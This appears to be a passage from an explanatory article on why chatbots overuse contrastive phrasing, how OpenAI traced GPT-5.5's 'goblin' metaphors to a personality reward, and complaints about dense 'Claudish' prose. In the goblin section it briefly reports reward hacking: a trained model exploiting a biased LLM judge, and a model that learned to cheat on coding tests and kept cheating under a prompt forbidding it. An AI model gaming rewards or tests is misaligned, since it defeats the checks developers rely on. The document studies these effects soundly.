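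Here $r(y)$ is the reward for an answer $y$, $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model writes it, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability after training. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so $r(y) - \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ must be the same for every answer. Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

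$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model uses "not X but Y" in 10% of its answers, and the reward model gives those answers a bonus of $2\beta$ but otherwise scores all answers alike. The weight of the "not X but Y" answers rises from 0.10 to $0.10 \times e^2 \approx 0.74$, while the other answers keep a weight of 0.90. The pattern's new share is $0.74 / (0.74 + 0.90)$, or about 45%.

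A weak preference among raters can produce such a bonus. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which an answer whose reward is higher by $d$ beats the other with odds of $e^d$ to 1. If raters choose the answer with the phrase 55% of the time, $d$ is $\ln(55/45)$, or about 0.2. This is $2\beta$ when $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting for DPO. DPO has no separate reward model, but it is designed to reach the same solution.

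The formula multiplies a phrasing's starting frequency, so a phrasing that starts in 0.1% of answers would reach only 0.7% with the same bonus. The formula assumes that training reaches the best solution, but real training usually stops earlier.

### Why familiarity alone is not enough

Raters might favour a phrasing simply because it is familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this *typicality bias* and proposes it as a cause of *mode collapse*, where an assistant keeps giving nearly the same answer. In the paper's example, a model asked five times for a coffee joke tells the same one each time, about a coffee that files a police report because it "got mugged".

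They treat the reward as the answer's true usefulness plus a bonus for being probable under the base model:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y)$$

Putting this into the earlier solution turns the logarithm into a power:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If $\alpha$ is positive, $\gamma$ is greater than 1, so common answers become more common and rare ones rarer. The effect is clearest when many answers are equally useful, as with jokes, because familiarity then determines which ones are preferred.

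To check that $\alpha$ is positive, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings. Raters tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer that was more probable under a base model. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These estimates use the average log-probability per token, so they can't be used directly in the formula for $\gamma$, which uses the probability of the whole answer.

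If "not X but Y" started out rare, typicality bias would make it rarer. Suppose $\gamma$ is 3, the phrasing has a probability of 10%, and a single plain wording has the other 90%. Their weights become $0.1^3 = 0.001$ and $0.9^3 = 0.729$, so the phrasing's probability falls to about 0.1%. Typicality bias alone therefore can't explain a pattern that starts out rarer than its main alternative.

The result changes if the plain answers are scattered. With 90 plain wordings at 1% each, "not X but Y" would be the most typical single answer, and a power of 3 would raise it to 92%. Nobody has measured which case better fits this construction. Fine-tuning also doesn't always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and dataset.

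### What raters choose

Zamaraeva and colleagues looked for a preference in four public datasets that developers use to train open models. LLM judges rated two of them and people rated the other two. For each pair of answers, the researchers recorded which forms of contrast each answer contained, then estimated how much each form changed the odds of winning, after allowing for length. A value above 1 means that raters favoured answers with the form:

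| Form | HelpSteer2 (people) | HelpSteer3 (people) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | Tülu 3 (GPT-4o) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "rather than" | 1.37 | 1.24 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| "instead of" | 1.23 | 1.31 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| "not only X but Y" | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| "Y, not X" | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 0.90 |
| "not X but Y" | 1.06 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

People favoured "rather than" more than the LLM judges did. The HelpSteer3 value of 1.24 means that, between two answers of equal length, one with the phrase would beat one without it about 55% of the time. This preference is the same size as in the worked example, so with $\beta = 0.1$, full optimisation on HelpSteer3 could raise "rather than" from 10% of answers to almost half. The Tülu 3 value of 1.09 would raise it only to about 21%.

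These figures may overstate how much voters favour the phrase itself. A good answer often has to distinguish between similar things, so it may contain more contrasts but win for other reasons. The researchers controlled only for length.

The figures for "instead of" support this doubt. People favoured it about as much as "rather than", yet it became rarer in research papers while "rather than" became much more common. If the preferences in these datasets were typical of those behind commercial models, both phrases should have become more common.

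Peng and colleagues found even less in the preference data for Mandarin. In the Tülu 3 data, 86 preferred answers and 75 rejected ones contained the construction, out of about 272,000 pairs. In the data for OLMo 2, another open model, 253 preferred answers and 200 rejected ones did, out of about 377,000 pairs. The construction was more common in preferred answers in both datasets, but they share most of their prompts, so they are not independent. The difference also disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length and the proportion of Chinese text, with odds ratios of 0.95 and 1.04 and wide margins of error spanning 1.

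### Scoring the same sentence with and without the contrast

Reward models allow a cleaner test, because a researcher can change one clause and leave everything else alone. Zamaraeva and colleagues took 424 sentences with "rather than" from research papers and scored three versions of each. An invented example shows the design:

- Original: "We train on the full corpus rather than a filtered subset."
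- Deleted: "We train on the full corpus."
- Control: "We train on the full corpus with the default settings."

The control replaces the contrast with an ordinary clause of about the same length. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote these clauses. The four reward models came from one open family, Skywork-Reward-V2, and each received the preceding sentence of the paper with a request for the next one. The table gives the average differences in score:

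| Reward model | Original minus deleted | Control minus deleted | Original minus control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.54 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.46 | 1.33 | 1.13 |

All four models scored the sentence higher with its contrast than without it. But the control clause produced 54% to 70% of that gain, so most of the preference is for more text. The contrast's remaining advantage was statistically significant for every model, and differences in how positive the sentences sounded did not explain it.

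That remainder could still come from something other than the contrast. The original clause was part of its author's argument, while a model added the control, so the control may have fitted the paper less well. With only one control per sentence, the test can't separate the effect of the clause's form from that of its content. For the 90 sentences from 2019, the original clearly beat the control with only two of the four models.

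In the same scores, three of the four models gave a larger bonus to the clauses that annoyed one of the two annotators than to those that annotator found legitimate, even after the researchers allowed for length. For the other annotator, the bonuses did not clearly differ. If commercial reward models behave similarly, training could favour the uses that annoy some readers.

### Order, deletion and need in Mandarin

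Peng and colleagues took whole answers that contained "not X, but Y" and made two edited versions of each, one that reversed the order to "Y, not X" and one that kept only Y. Five open reward models scored the originals and the edited versions. Three of them (FsfairX, Skywork and OffsetBias) preferred the original to the reversed version in 68.3% to 76.8% of comparisons, excluding ties. ArmoRM had a weaker preference for the original, and InternLM2 preferred the reversed version.

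These comparisons used only *optional* contrasts, which are correct but unneeded according to the researchers' decision tree. The result shows that three reward models favour one order even when the answer needs no contrast. It does not show that they favour contrast over plain statement, because the reversed version also rejects X. The original may also have an advantage because the next sentence of the answer was written to follow Y.

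The version that keeps only Y is more informative. The researchers selected pairs in which a separate model had given both versions the same score on every measure of general quality. Among these, FsfairX, Skywork and ArmoRM scored the original higher in 68% to 69% of comparisons without a tie. OffsetBias and InternLM2 were close to even, at 53% and 54%. Each percentage comes from only 52 to 57 comparisons. The original is also longer, and Zamaraeva's control clauses show how much extra text can affect a reward model's scores.

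Two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compared the same versions. On a scale where 0.5 is a tie and 1 is a strong preference for the original, Sonnet's average depended very little on whether the contrast was needed:

| Kind of contrast | Sonnet's score for the original against Y alone |
| --- | --- |
| Needed | 0.632 |
| Unneeded: nothing in the context brought up X | 0.630 |
| Unneeded: the correction settled nothing new | 0.638 |

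GPT-6.1 Sol's preference was much weaker, at 0.519 for unneeded contrasts, but it was equally unaffected by whether the contrast was needed. Errors in the labels could hide a small difference between needed and unneeded contrasts, because even trained annotators disagreed about some cases.

Sonnet 5.5 had produced the original labels, so it could recognise many contrasts as unneeded when a decision tree directed it to check. But it did not score them lower when it judged the whole answer. In the commentary on Messi's World Cup title described earlier, the judge called the contrast "slightly odd logically" but still preferred it because it "reads smoothly and passionately".

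### What an instruction to be honest does

Developers also train assistants to be honest and to avoid overclaiming. A disavowal, in which a writer declines to make a stronger claim, is an easy way to look careful. Zamaraeva and colleagues tested the connection between honesty and disavowals with UltraFeedback, whose creators had added a randomly chosen principle to the instructions for each of 256,000 answers. Because the choice was random, a difference in phrasing between answers written under different principles is an effect of the instruction.

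An instruction to be honest raised the odds of "rather than" by 15% and of "not X but Y" by 34% compared with an instruction to be helpful, and lowered the odds of "not only X but Y" by 32%. The models thus corrected claims more often and built on them less often. An instruction to state an explicit level of confidence did not raise the odds of any of these forms, perhaps because a statement such as "I am 70% sure" makes other signs of caution less necessary.

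Revisions give some further support. When models revised their own research papers after a critical review, they more often used "rather than" to disavow a stronger claim. The share of uses that did this rose from 3 of 50 to 13 of 50 in GPT-6 Sol's papers, and from 11% to 23% in papers by two Claude models. The reviews may have prompted this by objecting to overclaiming, but the researchers did not test that.

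The effect of the honesty instruction is small compared with the overuse in recent models. When GPT-6 Sol wrote from the titles and abstracts of 2019 papers, it used "rather than" 18 times as often as the original papers did. The models in UltraFeedback also date from 2023, and an instruction in a prompt is different from a reward during training. The experiment suggests that training for honesty could push models toward such phrasing, but it doesn't show that this happened.

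### Checkpoints from open models

If preference optimisation causes the habit, it should appear between the checkpoints before and after that stage. Zamaraeva and colleagues had three checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B write papers from real titles and abstracts. The checkpoints came after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The table gives uses of "rather than" per 1,000 words:

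| Source of titles | Original papers | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Final model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 papers | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 2026 papers | 1.11 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

The final model used the phrase no more often than the fine-tuned one, and never more often than the original authors. This suggests that post-training doesn't always produce the habit, but the test is weak because the papers were short and each checkpoint produced only 21 to 26 uses. Tülu 3's own preference data also favours "rather than" only slightly (1.09), so even if preference data does cause the habit, the expected rise for this model would be small.

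Peng and colleagues found that "not X but Y" became slightly more common in Mandarin after further training. They compared 12 checkpoints from five open model families on the same prompts. The rate rose from the base model to the fine-tuned model in all five families, and rose again after DPO in both families with a DPO checkpoint, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. The largest increase was 0.165 uses per 10,000 characters, or about one extra use per 60,000.

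Some of these increases depend on how the researchers counted. Leaving out answers that broke off early reverses the first OLMo 2 result, and a few answers that repeated the construction many times account for much of the MiMo family's rate. Ten of the 12 checkpoints stayed below 0.5 uses per 10,000 Chinese characters, about half the human rate, while all the commercial models in the study were well above the human rate.

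The two kinds of evidence are hard to reconcile, because several open reward models favour the construction but the open assistants in these studies hardly use it. The two papers tested only open reward models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish theirs. Zamaraeva and colleagues attribute the habit to the commercial companies' preference data and training objectives. That is possible, and stronger optimisation would also enlarge the effect of a small reward bonus. But the results from open models show only that a reward model can have such a preference, not that the preference produced the habit in ChatGPT or Claude.

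### Can raters notice repetition?

Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that the construction survives training because raters judge answers in pairs. A single disavowal may look careful, and a rater who sees it once can't tell that the model has used the same device in its last eight answers. The reward formula can't detect the repetition either, because it scores each answer on its own. In the worked example, no rater would have seen the repetition, but someone who reads 20 answers would meet the phrase about nine times after training, compared with twice before.

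The conjecture fits the finding that only about one use in ten annoyed an annotator, while about half of the 2026 papers contained at least one that did. It would also apply to other stock patterns that become a problem through repetition, such as a favourite joke or a standard opening.

But a rater can notice repetition within one long answer. Among answers in the OLMo 2 data that contained the Mandarin construction, preferred ones used it 1.21 times on average and rejected ones 1.36 times. This may reflect a mild dislike of repetition, though the number of answers is small. The Tülu 3 data showed almost no difference, apart from one preferred answer that used the construction 41 times.

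The conjecture also explains only why training fails to remove a habit, not why raters would favour contrasts in the first place or why Tülu 3, which also learned from pairs, did not acquire the habit. Researchers could test it directly by showing raters either one answer or ten from each of two models, only one of which often uses contrasts. If raters preferred that model when they saw one answer from each, but the other model when they saw ten, repetition would be the likely reason.

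### Other explanations

OpenAI has acknowledged the overuse but has not given a cause. Laurentia Romaniuk, a product manager for model behaviour at the company, told The Atlantic in July 2026 that ChatGPT uses "contrastive phrasing" too often and can sound formulaic. *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious* (Oremus, 2026) reports that the company is working on ways to broaden ChatGPT's repertoire and that Romaniuk suggested users try custom instructions in the meantime. Anthropic and Google did not respond to interview requests.

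The computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty told Oremus that human raters plausibly gave the construction high marks because it creates an impression of insight, as if the model were reasoning its way from a poor description to a better one. His explanation agrees with the ratings in HelpSteer, but several other explanations don't depend on raters.

Models may have learned the "not X but Y" construction from advertising and social media. Oremus recalls a frozen-pizza slogan from the 1990s, "It's not delivery. It's DiGiorno." *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history* (Dolan, 2026) gives a more recent kind of slogan, "We do not sell products. We build experiences." In Il Post's *Perché i chatbot sono fissati con* (2026), the linguist Beatrice Cristalli says the construction spread online because it catches attention through surprise.

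Such text could supply the starting probability that post-training then increases, but it is a poor explanation on its own. Advertising was on the web long before 2024, yet GPT-4o used "rather than" no more often than human researchers did. If web text were enough, base models should also show the habit, but the open base models in the Mandarin study used the construction less than their fine-tuned versions did. "Rather than", the form that has increased most in research papers, is also not typical of slogans.

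Newer training data contains much more chatbot writing than older data did. Elyas Masrour, an engineer at the AI-detection company Pangram, told Oremus that training on such text makes a habit hard to remove. Chakrabarty added that some companies also use AI raters, which may favour the same constructions. The two LLM judges in the Mandarin study did prefer unneeded contrasts. This loop could strengthen a habit with each generation, but it doesn't explain how the habit started.

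**Left-to-right generation.** A model writes one token at a time and cannot go back to change a word. Several experts suggested to Oremus that a contrast lets the model postpone a difficult choice. After "This is", the words "not just" are a safe continuation, and the model can then write the obvious description before a more striking one.

This account fits "not X but Y", in which the rejected description comes first, but not "Y rather than X" or "Y, not X", in which the model has to choose Y before it writes the contrast. The last two forms increased most in research papers, while "not X but Y" increased only modestly. GPT-4o and Tülu 3 also generate text from left to right, and neither overused "rather than".

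People often ask chatbots to explain a confusing distinction or check a belief, and a human expert would also answer many such questions with a contrast. This could explain part of the gap in the Mandarin study, where the people and the models responded to different prompts. It can't explain why models given the same prompt differ. Given the same titles and abstracts, GPT-6 Sol overused "rather than" and GPT-4o didn't. About a quarter of the models' contrasts in Mandarin also rejected something that hadn't come up in the context.

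The newsletter Cybernetic Forests blames the "not X but Y" pattern on reinforcement learning that rewards correct solutions to problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics. A model that works through a problem in words may write "it wasn't Thursday, it was Wednesday" before reaching the right answer, and training then reinforces the language that led there. This explanation is consistent with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, which reason before they answer and overuse "rather than".

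The newsletter doesn't test the idea, and the phrase did not become more common in Tülu 3's last stage, which uses rewards of this kind. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the phrase appeared so few times in the comparison. A better test would compare checkpoints before and after a long period of reasoning training.

Several of these causes could work together, since the reward formula includes both a starting probability and a bonus. Peng and colleagues propose an experiment that would isolate the bonus. Researchers would start several training runs from the same fine-tuned model, with the same prompts and amount of training, but edit the contrasts out of the preference pairs in only some runs. They would repeat the process with different random seeds. If only the runs that kept the contrasts developed the habit, the preference data would be the cause in that model. Only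 a commercial assistant's developer can examine the rewards used to train it, as OpenAI did when ChatGPT began to mention goblins.

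## OpenAI's goblins: a habit traced to one reward

In late April 2026, users found that the instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, prohibited its model, GPT-5.5, from mentioning goblins, trolls, pigeons or any other creature unless it was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request (Willison, 2026).

GPT-5.5 often used creatures such as goblins and gremlins as metaphors. A Business Insider article, reposted by Techflie as *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking* (2026), gives two examples. The model recommended camera equipment to one user for "filthy neon sparkle goblin mode" and told another that it wouldn't leave "a little perf gremlin running unattended" ("perf" is short for performance).

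OpenAI explained the habit on 29 April in *Where the goblins came from* (2026), using its internal records of rewards and training data.

### From a complaint to a reward

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the company to include both words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was not especially alarmed. It has published only these relative increases, so "goblin" could still have been rare.

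Mentions of the creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Some users complained that "goblin" appeared in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*. This time OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's preset personalities. Its system prompt asked for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who undercuts pretension with playful language. The published parts of the prompt don't mention creatures.

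Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many:

$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

OpenAI argues that an internet trend would have distributed mentions of goblins more evenly. A playful prompt alone could explain why the mentions were concentrated, but not easily why they kept rising from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore suspected the training that taught its models to follow personality instructions.

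OpenAI used Codex to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to give higher scores to the answers containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked.

### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned the creatures without it. OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if the word had gone from 2% to 6% of Nerdy answers, it might have gone from 0.03% to 0.09% of the others.

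This can happen because the same parameters produce all of a model's answers. A change that makes "goblin" more likely after one prompt can make it more likely after others too. But it doesn't always happen, as Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, found in an experiment inspired by OpenAI's report. They fine-tuned small open models on answers that always mentioned a goblin, and varied the system prompt that accompanied the examples. The table shows how often the trained models then mentioned goblins, averaged over three persona prompts:

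| Training | With the persona prompt | With other prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

A habit that the model learned only under a persona did not spread beyond it, including when the training prompt was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. But if the model had already learned to mention goblins without a system prompt, more training under a persona raised the rate of goblin mentions outside that persona from 46.4% to 68.0%.

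By analogy, the Nerdy reward would have spread goblins more easily if ChatGPT's ordinary answers already contained some. The comparison is loose, because ChatGPT's ordinary answers mentioned goblins far less often than these models did, and OpenAI's reward acted through reinforcement learning. In a separate experiment by Zhao and colleagues, reinforcement learning alone spread a behaviour. A model learned to cheat on coding tests under a programmer prompt. It cheated in 50% of its answers with that prompt and in 42% to 55% with three other prompts, including one that told it not to cheat.

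### The five-step loop

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could have spread the habit further:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the high-scoring answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. Training makes the word more common in the answers that the model generates.
4. Developers use some of these answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. A model that learns from the examples uses the word even more readily.

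The first three steps can happen within a single training run. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested something similar by giving an LLM judge a bias towards certain words. On both datasets, the model being trained learned to exploit the bias. Its score from the biased judge kept rising while its score without the bias levelled off or fell.

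The fourth step is training a new model on an older model's answers, which can pass on the older model's phrasing even if nobody gives the new one the original reward. An answer written under the Nerdy prompt could enter the new training set without that prompt, and the new model would then learn to mention goblins as part of its ordinary style. OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept the prompts. Removing them could matter a great deal, because in Zhao's experiment goblin answers taught under the generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts.

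OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

A new model can inherit a habit by copying an older model's answers, but the habit grows only if something else favours it, such as a reward. Suppose a model mentions goblins in one answer per 1,000, and a reward triples that to three. A new model that imitates those answers perfectly also starts at three. If its developers apply the same reward and it triples the rate again, the new model reaches nine, and the model after that reaches 27. Without the reward, the rate would stay at about three, unless the developers chose training examples that also favoured the word.

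GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy answers out of the comparison. The fine-tuning data can explain why GPT-5.5 had the habit, but the increase suggests that some part of its training still favoured creature words. OpenAI says GPT-5.5's training began before the company had found the cause, but doesn't say whether that training included the Nerdy reward.

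### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds. The change removed the prompt that led to most of the mentions but did not change the model.

For later models, OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins, which should stop the loop at its first step. It also filtered out training data in which creatures appeared in irrelevant contexts, as it announced on X in *Goblin and related magical mentions were overrewarded in training* (2026). This targets the fourth step, where a new model would learn the habit from old answers. Limiting the filter to irrelevant contexts makes sense, because a model still has to answer questions about folklore and pigeons.

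Both came too late for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI employees began testing it in Codex, they noticed the goblins immediately, and the company added the instruction that users later found. The instruction affects what the model writes only while it is present, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it. Arena, the chatbot comparison site, ran GPT-5.5 without the instruction and found that it used "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" more than earlier models did, especially outside its high-thinking mode.

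Zhao and colleagues tested another remedy, meant to confine a habit to the persona it was trained with. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty for changing the model's answers when no system prompt was present. In one model trained on goblin answers under the "helpful assistant" prompt, the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. A developer could use such a penalty to keep a playful personality without making the model playful elsewhere. OpenAI has not said whether it does anything similar.

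### How strong the evidence is

OpenAI's explanation rests on four correlations that fit together: the concentration of goblins in Nerdy answers, the scores from the Nerdy reward, the parallel rise in both conditions, and the goblins in the fine-tuning data. OpenAI has not published the direct test, which would be to train the same model with and without the Nerdy reward and compare the results.

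The comparison of scores also doesn't show whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" or a playful style. Answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways, so the reward may have favoured the playfulness. OpenAI could check this by replacing "goblin" with a plain word such as "problem" and scoring each answer again. Training would have made the word more common in either case, but correcting a general reward for playfulness requires a different fix from correcting a bias towards one word.

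OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it checked or how much higher the scores were. The 76.2% share could come from as few as 21 datasets, with 16 favouring the creature words. If the datasets were independent and each was equally likely to go either way, 16 or more would favour those words by chance in about one in 75 audits. The tendency is therefore probably real, but its size is unknown. Even a small bonus can make a pattern much more frequent during optimisation.

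An outside test just before OpenAI's report seemed to suggest that rewards were not the cause. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes asking several GPT models, ten times each, for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n". GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times, while GPT-5.5 answered "garden" nine times and never "goblin". GPT-5.5 also didn't mention goblins in any of its ten answers to an open question about fantasy and adventure. The post took this as evidence against human feedback as the cause, because a habit learned that way should have shown up in simple questions.

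The test was too small for that conclusion. If a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers, a set of ten answers will contain no goblins about 90% of the time. The test also asked about favourite words, which is weak evidence of the metaphors a model uses in a long conversation. It was run at a high reasoning setting, where Arena had found a smaller increase.

Another objection is that the goblin habit is older than GPT-5.1. Gizmodo reports that some users had noticed it for at least a year, or since about April 2025. ChatGPT didn't get preset personalities until that August, with GPT-5. OpenAI itself says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

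This makes it less likely that the Nerdy reward created the habit, but doesn't contradict the claim that the reward made it more common. The loop's second step needs a few goblins to start with, and ordinary training text could have supplied them. Readers of *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* pointed out that such creatures are common in old programmers' slang. An early Unix manual describes a gnome deep in the system that gathers the characters a user types. Nobody has shown that this slang was the source.

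The Codex instruction left the model itself unchanged, but removing the reward and filtering the data addressed the cause OpenAI had identified. At least one online commenter also called the fix superficial, which is true only of the instruction. A stronger criticism is that OpenAI fixed one reward after its users and staff had noticed one funny word. A reward that slightly favours "thoughtful" or "in practice" could shape a model's writing for much longer before anyone complained. OpenAI says the investigation produced new tools for auditing model behaviour, but it hasn't described what they can detect.

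Users had originally complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and Bogdanovici notes in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that OpenAI never explains what became of that problem. Mentions of goblins were easier to investigate than overfamiliarity because a program can count them.

There seem to be no public reports of the goblins returning in the GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 models. This is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published mention rates for these models, and users may have stopped looking once they lost interest in the joke. Even if the goblins were confirmed gone, it would be unclear which remedy worked, because OpenAI had both removed the reward and filtered the data before the later models. Repetition itself has not gone away, and OpenAI's *Model guidance* warns developers that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions" and advises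 them to specify the writing style they need.

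## Mannered and dense prose in the models of 2026

In 2026, users commonly complained that Claude wrote long sentences, invented compounds, used figures of speech where a literal phrase would do, and packed nouns together without the small words that usually connect them. These habits are harder for a program to count than a single word such as "goblin", because they involve whole sentences.

People nicknamed the style "Claudish". In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes it as the English of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and similar tools. It relies on compact technical terms such as "gated on" (dependent on) and "load-bearing" (essential). These terms already existed in technical fields, but Claude uses them unusually often and combines them into very short statements about complicated things. Deng built a translator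 for the style and has since noticed himself using one of its terms, "byte-identical".

atomic14's *My eyes! The output style does nothing!* (2026) gives an example from a code review. Claude reported "Twenty-seven echoes; most are two halves of a seam stated from each side". It probably meant that it had found 27 repeated passages, and that most of them described the same connection between two parts of the program, once from each side. To work this out, a reader has to guess what "echo" and "seam" mean here.

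In June, slhck.info (2026) complained about phrases such as "it does not survive contact with the source data", where "the source data contradict it" would do. Claude also wrote documents as corrections of something it had never explained, using labels such as "What holds up" and "What was wrong". "Not X but Y" sentences have the same fault when they reject something nobody has brought up.

The complaints cover two faults. Mannered prose replaces a plain statement with a figurative one, while dense prose leaves out words and explanations the reader needs. A sentence can have both, but they may have different causes.

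### Anthropic's definition of mannered prose

Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, lists "Prose runs long and dense" among the behaviours that developers may want to correct. The company offers an instruction for developers to add to their prompts, which DAIR.AI Academy's *Write better with Claude Fable 5.1* reproduces. The instruction starts with a definition: "Mannered prose substitutes metaphor and flourish for direct statement."

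Anthropic's examples of mannered prose are "a dial worth turning", used instead of "a parameter worth varying", and "this point earns its keep", used instead of "this point still matters". The company objects that such phrases draw attention to the writer and make the reader work harder. They are also imprecise, because a metaphor brings in connotations the writer didn't choose. "Dial", for example, suggests smooth adjustment in both directions, but a parameter may have only two settings. The remedy is to use a literal phrase whenever one is available.

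Developers who don't need the whole paragraph can use a shorter version: "Please remove all mannered prose." DAIR.AI prefers the full paragraph to a general request such as "Be concise", which doesn't specify the phrases to remove or their replacements.

DAIR.AI's example is an announcement for a budgeting app. In the mannered version, automatic imports give customers "a clearer runway", and manual entry is "a path you can continue to walk". In the plain version, imports can save time, and customers can still enter every expense by hand. The plain version is easier to read and also more informative, because customers can't tell from "runway" what they gain.

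### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* had already warned that the previous model could become hard to follow in long conversations with many tool calls (steps where it runs a command or searches for something). The model might then write in chains of arrows, use overly technical phrasing, or refer to thinking that the user never saw.

For example, a report of this kind might read "cache-key fix → auth tests red → rolled back". A clearer version would be "I changed how the program labels its stored data, but the login tests then failed, so I undid the change."

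Anthropic's suggested instruction allows the model to use shorthand while working but not in the final summary, because the reader may not have seen any of the work. The summary should open with the outcome and use complete sentences, without arrow chains, "hyphen-stacked compounds" or labels the model made up earlier. Separate advice on brevity is to shorten output by leaving out details that wouldn't affect what the reader does next, not by compressing what remains, because "readability matters more".

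Anthropic also changed the system prompt of its Claude apps with Fable 5.1. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares the two published versions. The new prompt instructs Claude to keep its responses "focused, brief, and concise", to give a high-level summary unless the user asks for more, and to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", because such words come off as disingenuous. None of the style changes Willison describes concerns metaphor or compressed wording. The instruction to be brief could make Claude's prose denser, since a model can shorten a response by compressing its sentences, a problem Anthropic had warned developers about.

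*What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026), which relies on a leaked copy, reports that the formatting rules also changed. The old prompt required Claude to write reports and explanations as prose, with no bullet points or numbered lists unless the user asked for them. The new one allows lists whenever the content is complicated enough for them to help. Fitting eight separate findings into paragraphs tends to make the paragraphs crowded, so the old rule may have contributed to the density. The new rule didn't fully solve the problem, since Anthropic's guide for Fable 5.1 includes advice for chat replies that have too little structure.

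These prompts are weak evidence about the complaints. Anthropic doesn't publish the prompt for Claude Code, the tool most closely associated with Claudish, and Willison found that the published version of the app's prompt is incomplete.

Anthropic and outside testers seem to disagree about whether Fable 5.1 was an improvement. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists "writing density" among the ways Fable 5.1 differs from Fable 5, which suggests that the newer model needed more correction. But Parrott and Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, called the first Fable "slow and hard to understand" and described Fable 5.1 as different and suitable for everyone. They were reviewing the whole product, so they may have meant more than its prose.

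Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports the testers' finding, mentioned above, that Fable 5.2 communicates more clearly than earlier versions. It gives no figure for the size of the improvement. Fable 5.2's poor result for natural expression suggests that clearer prose doesn't necessarily sound more natural.

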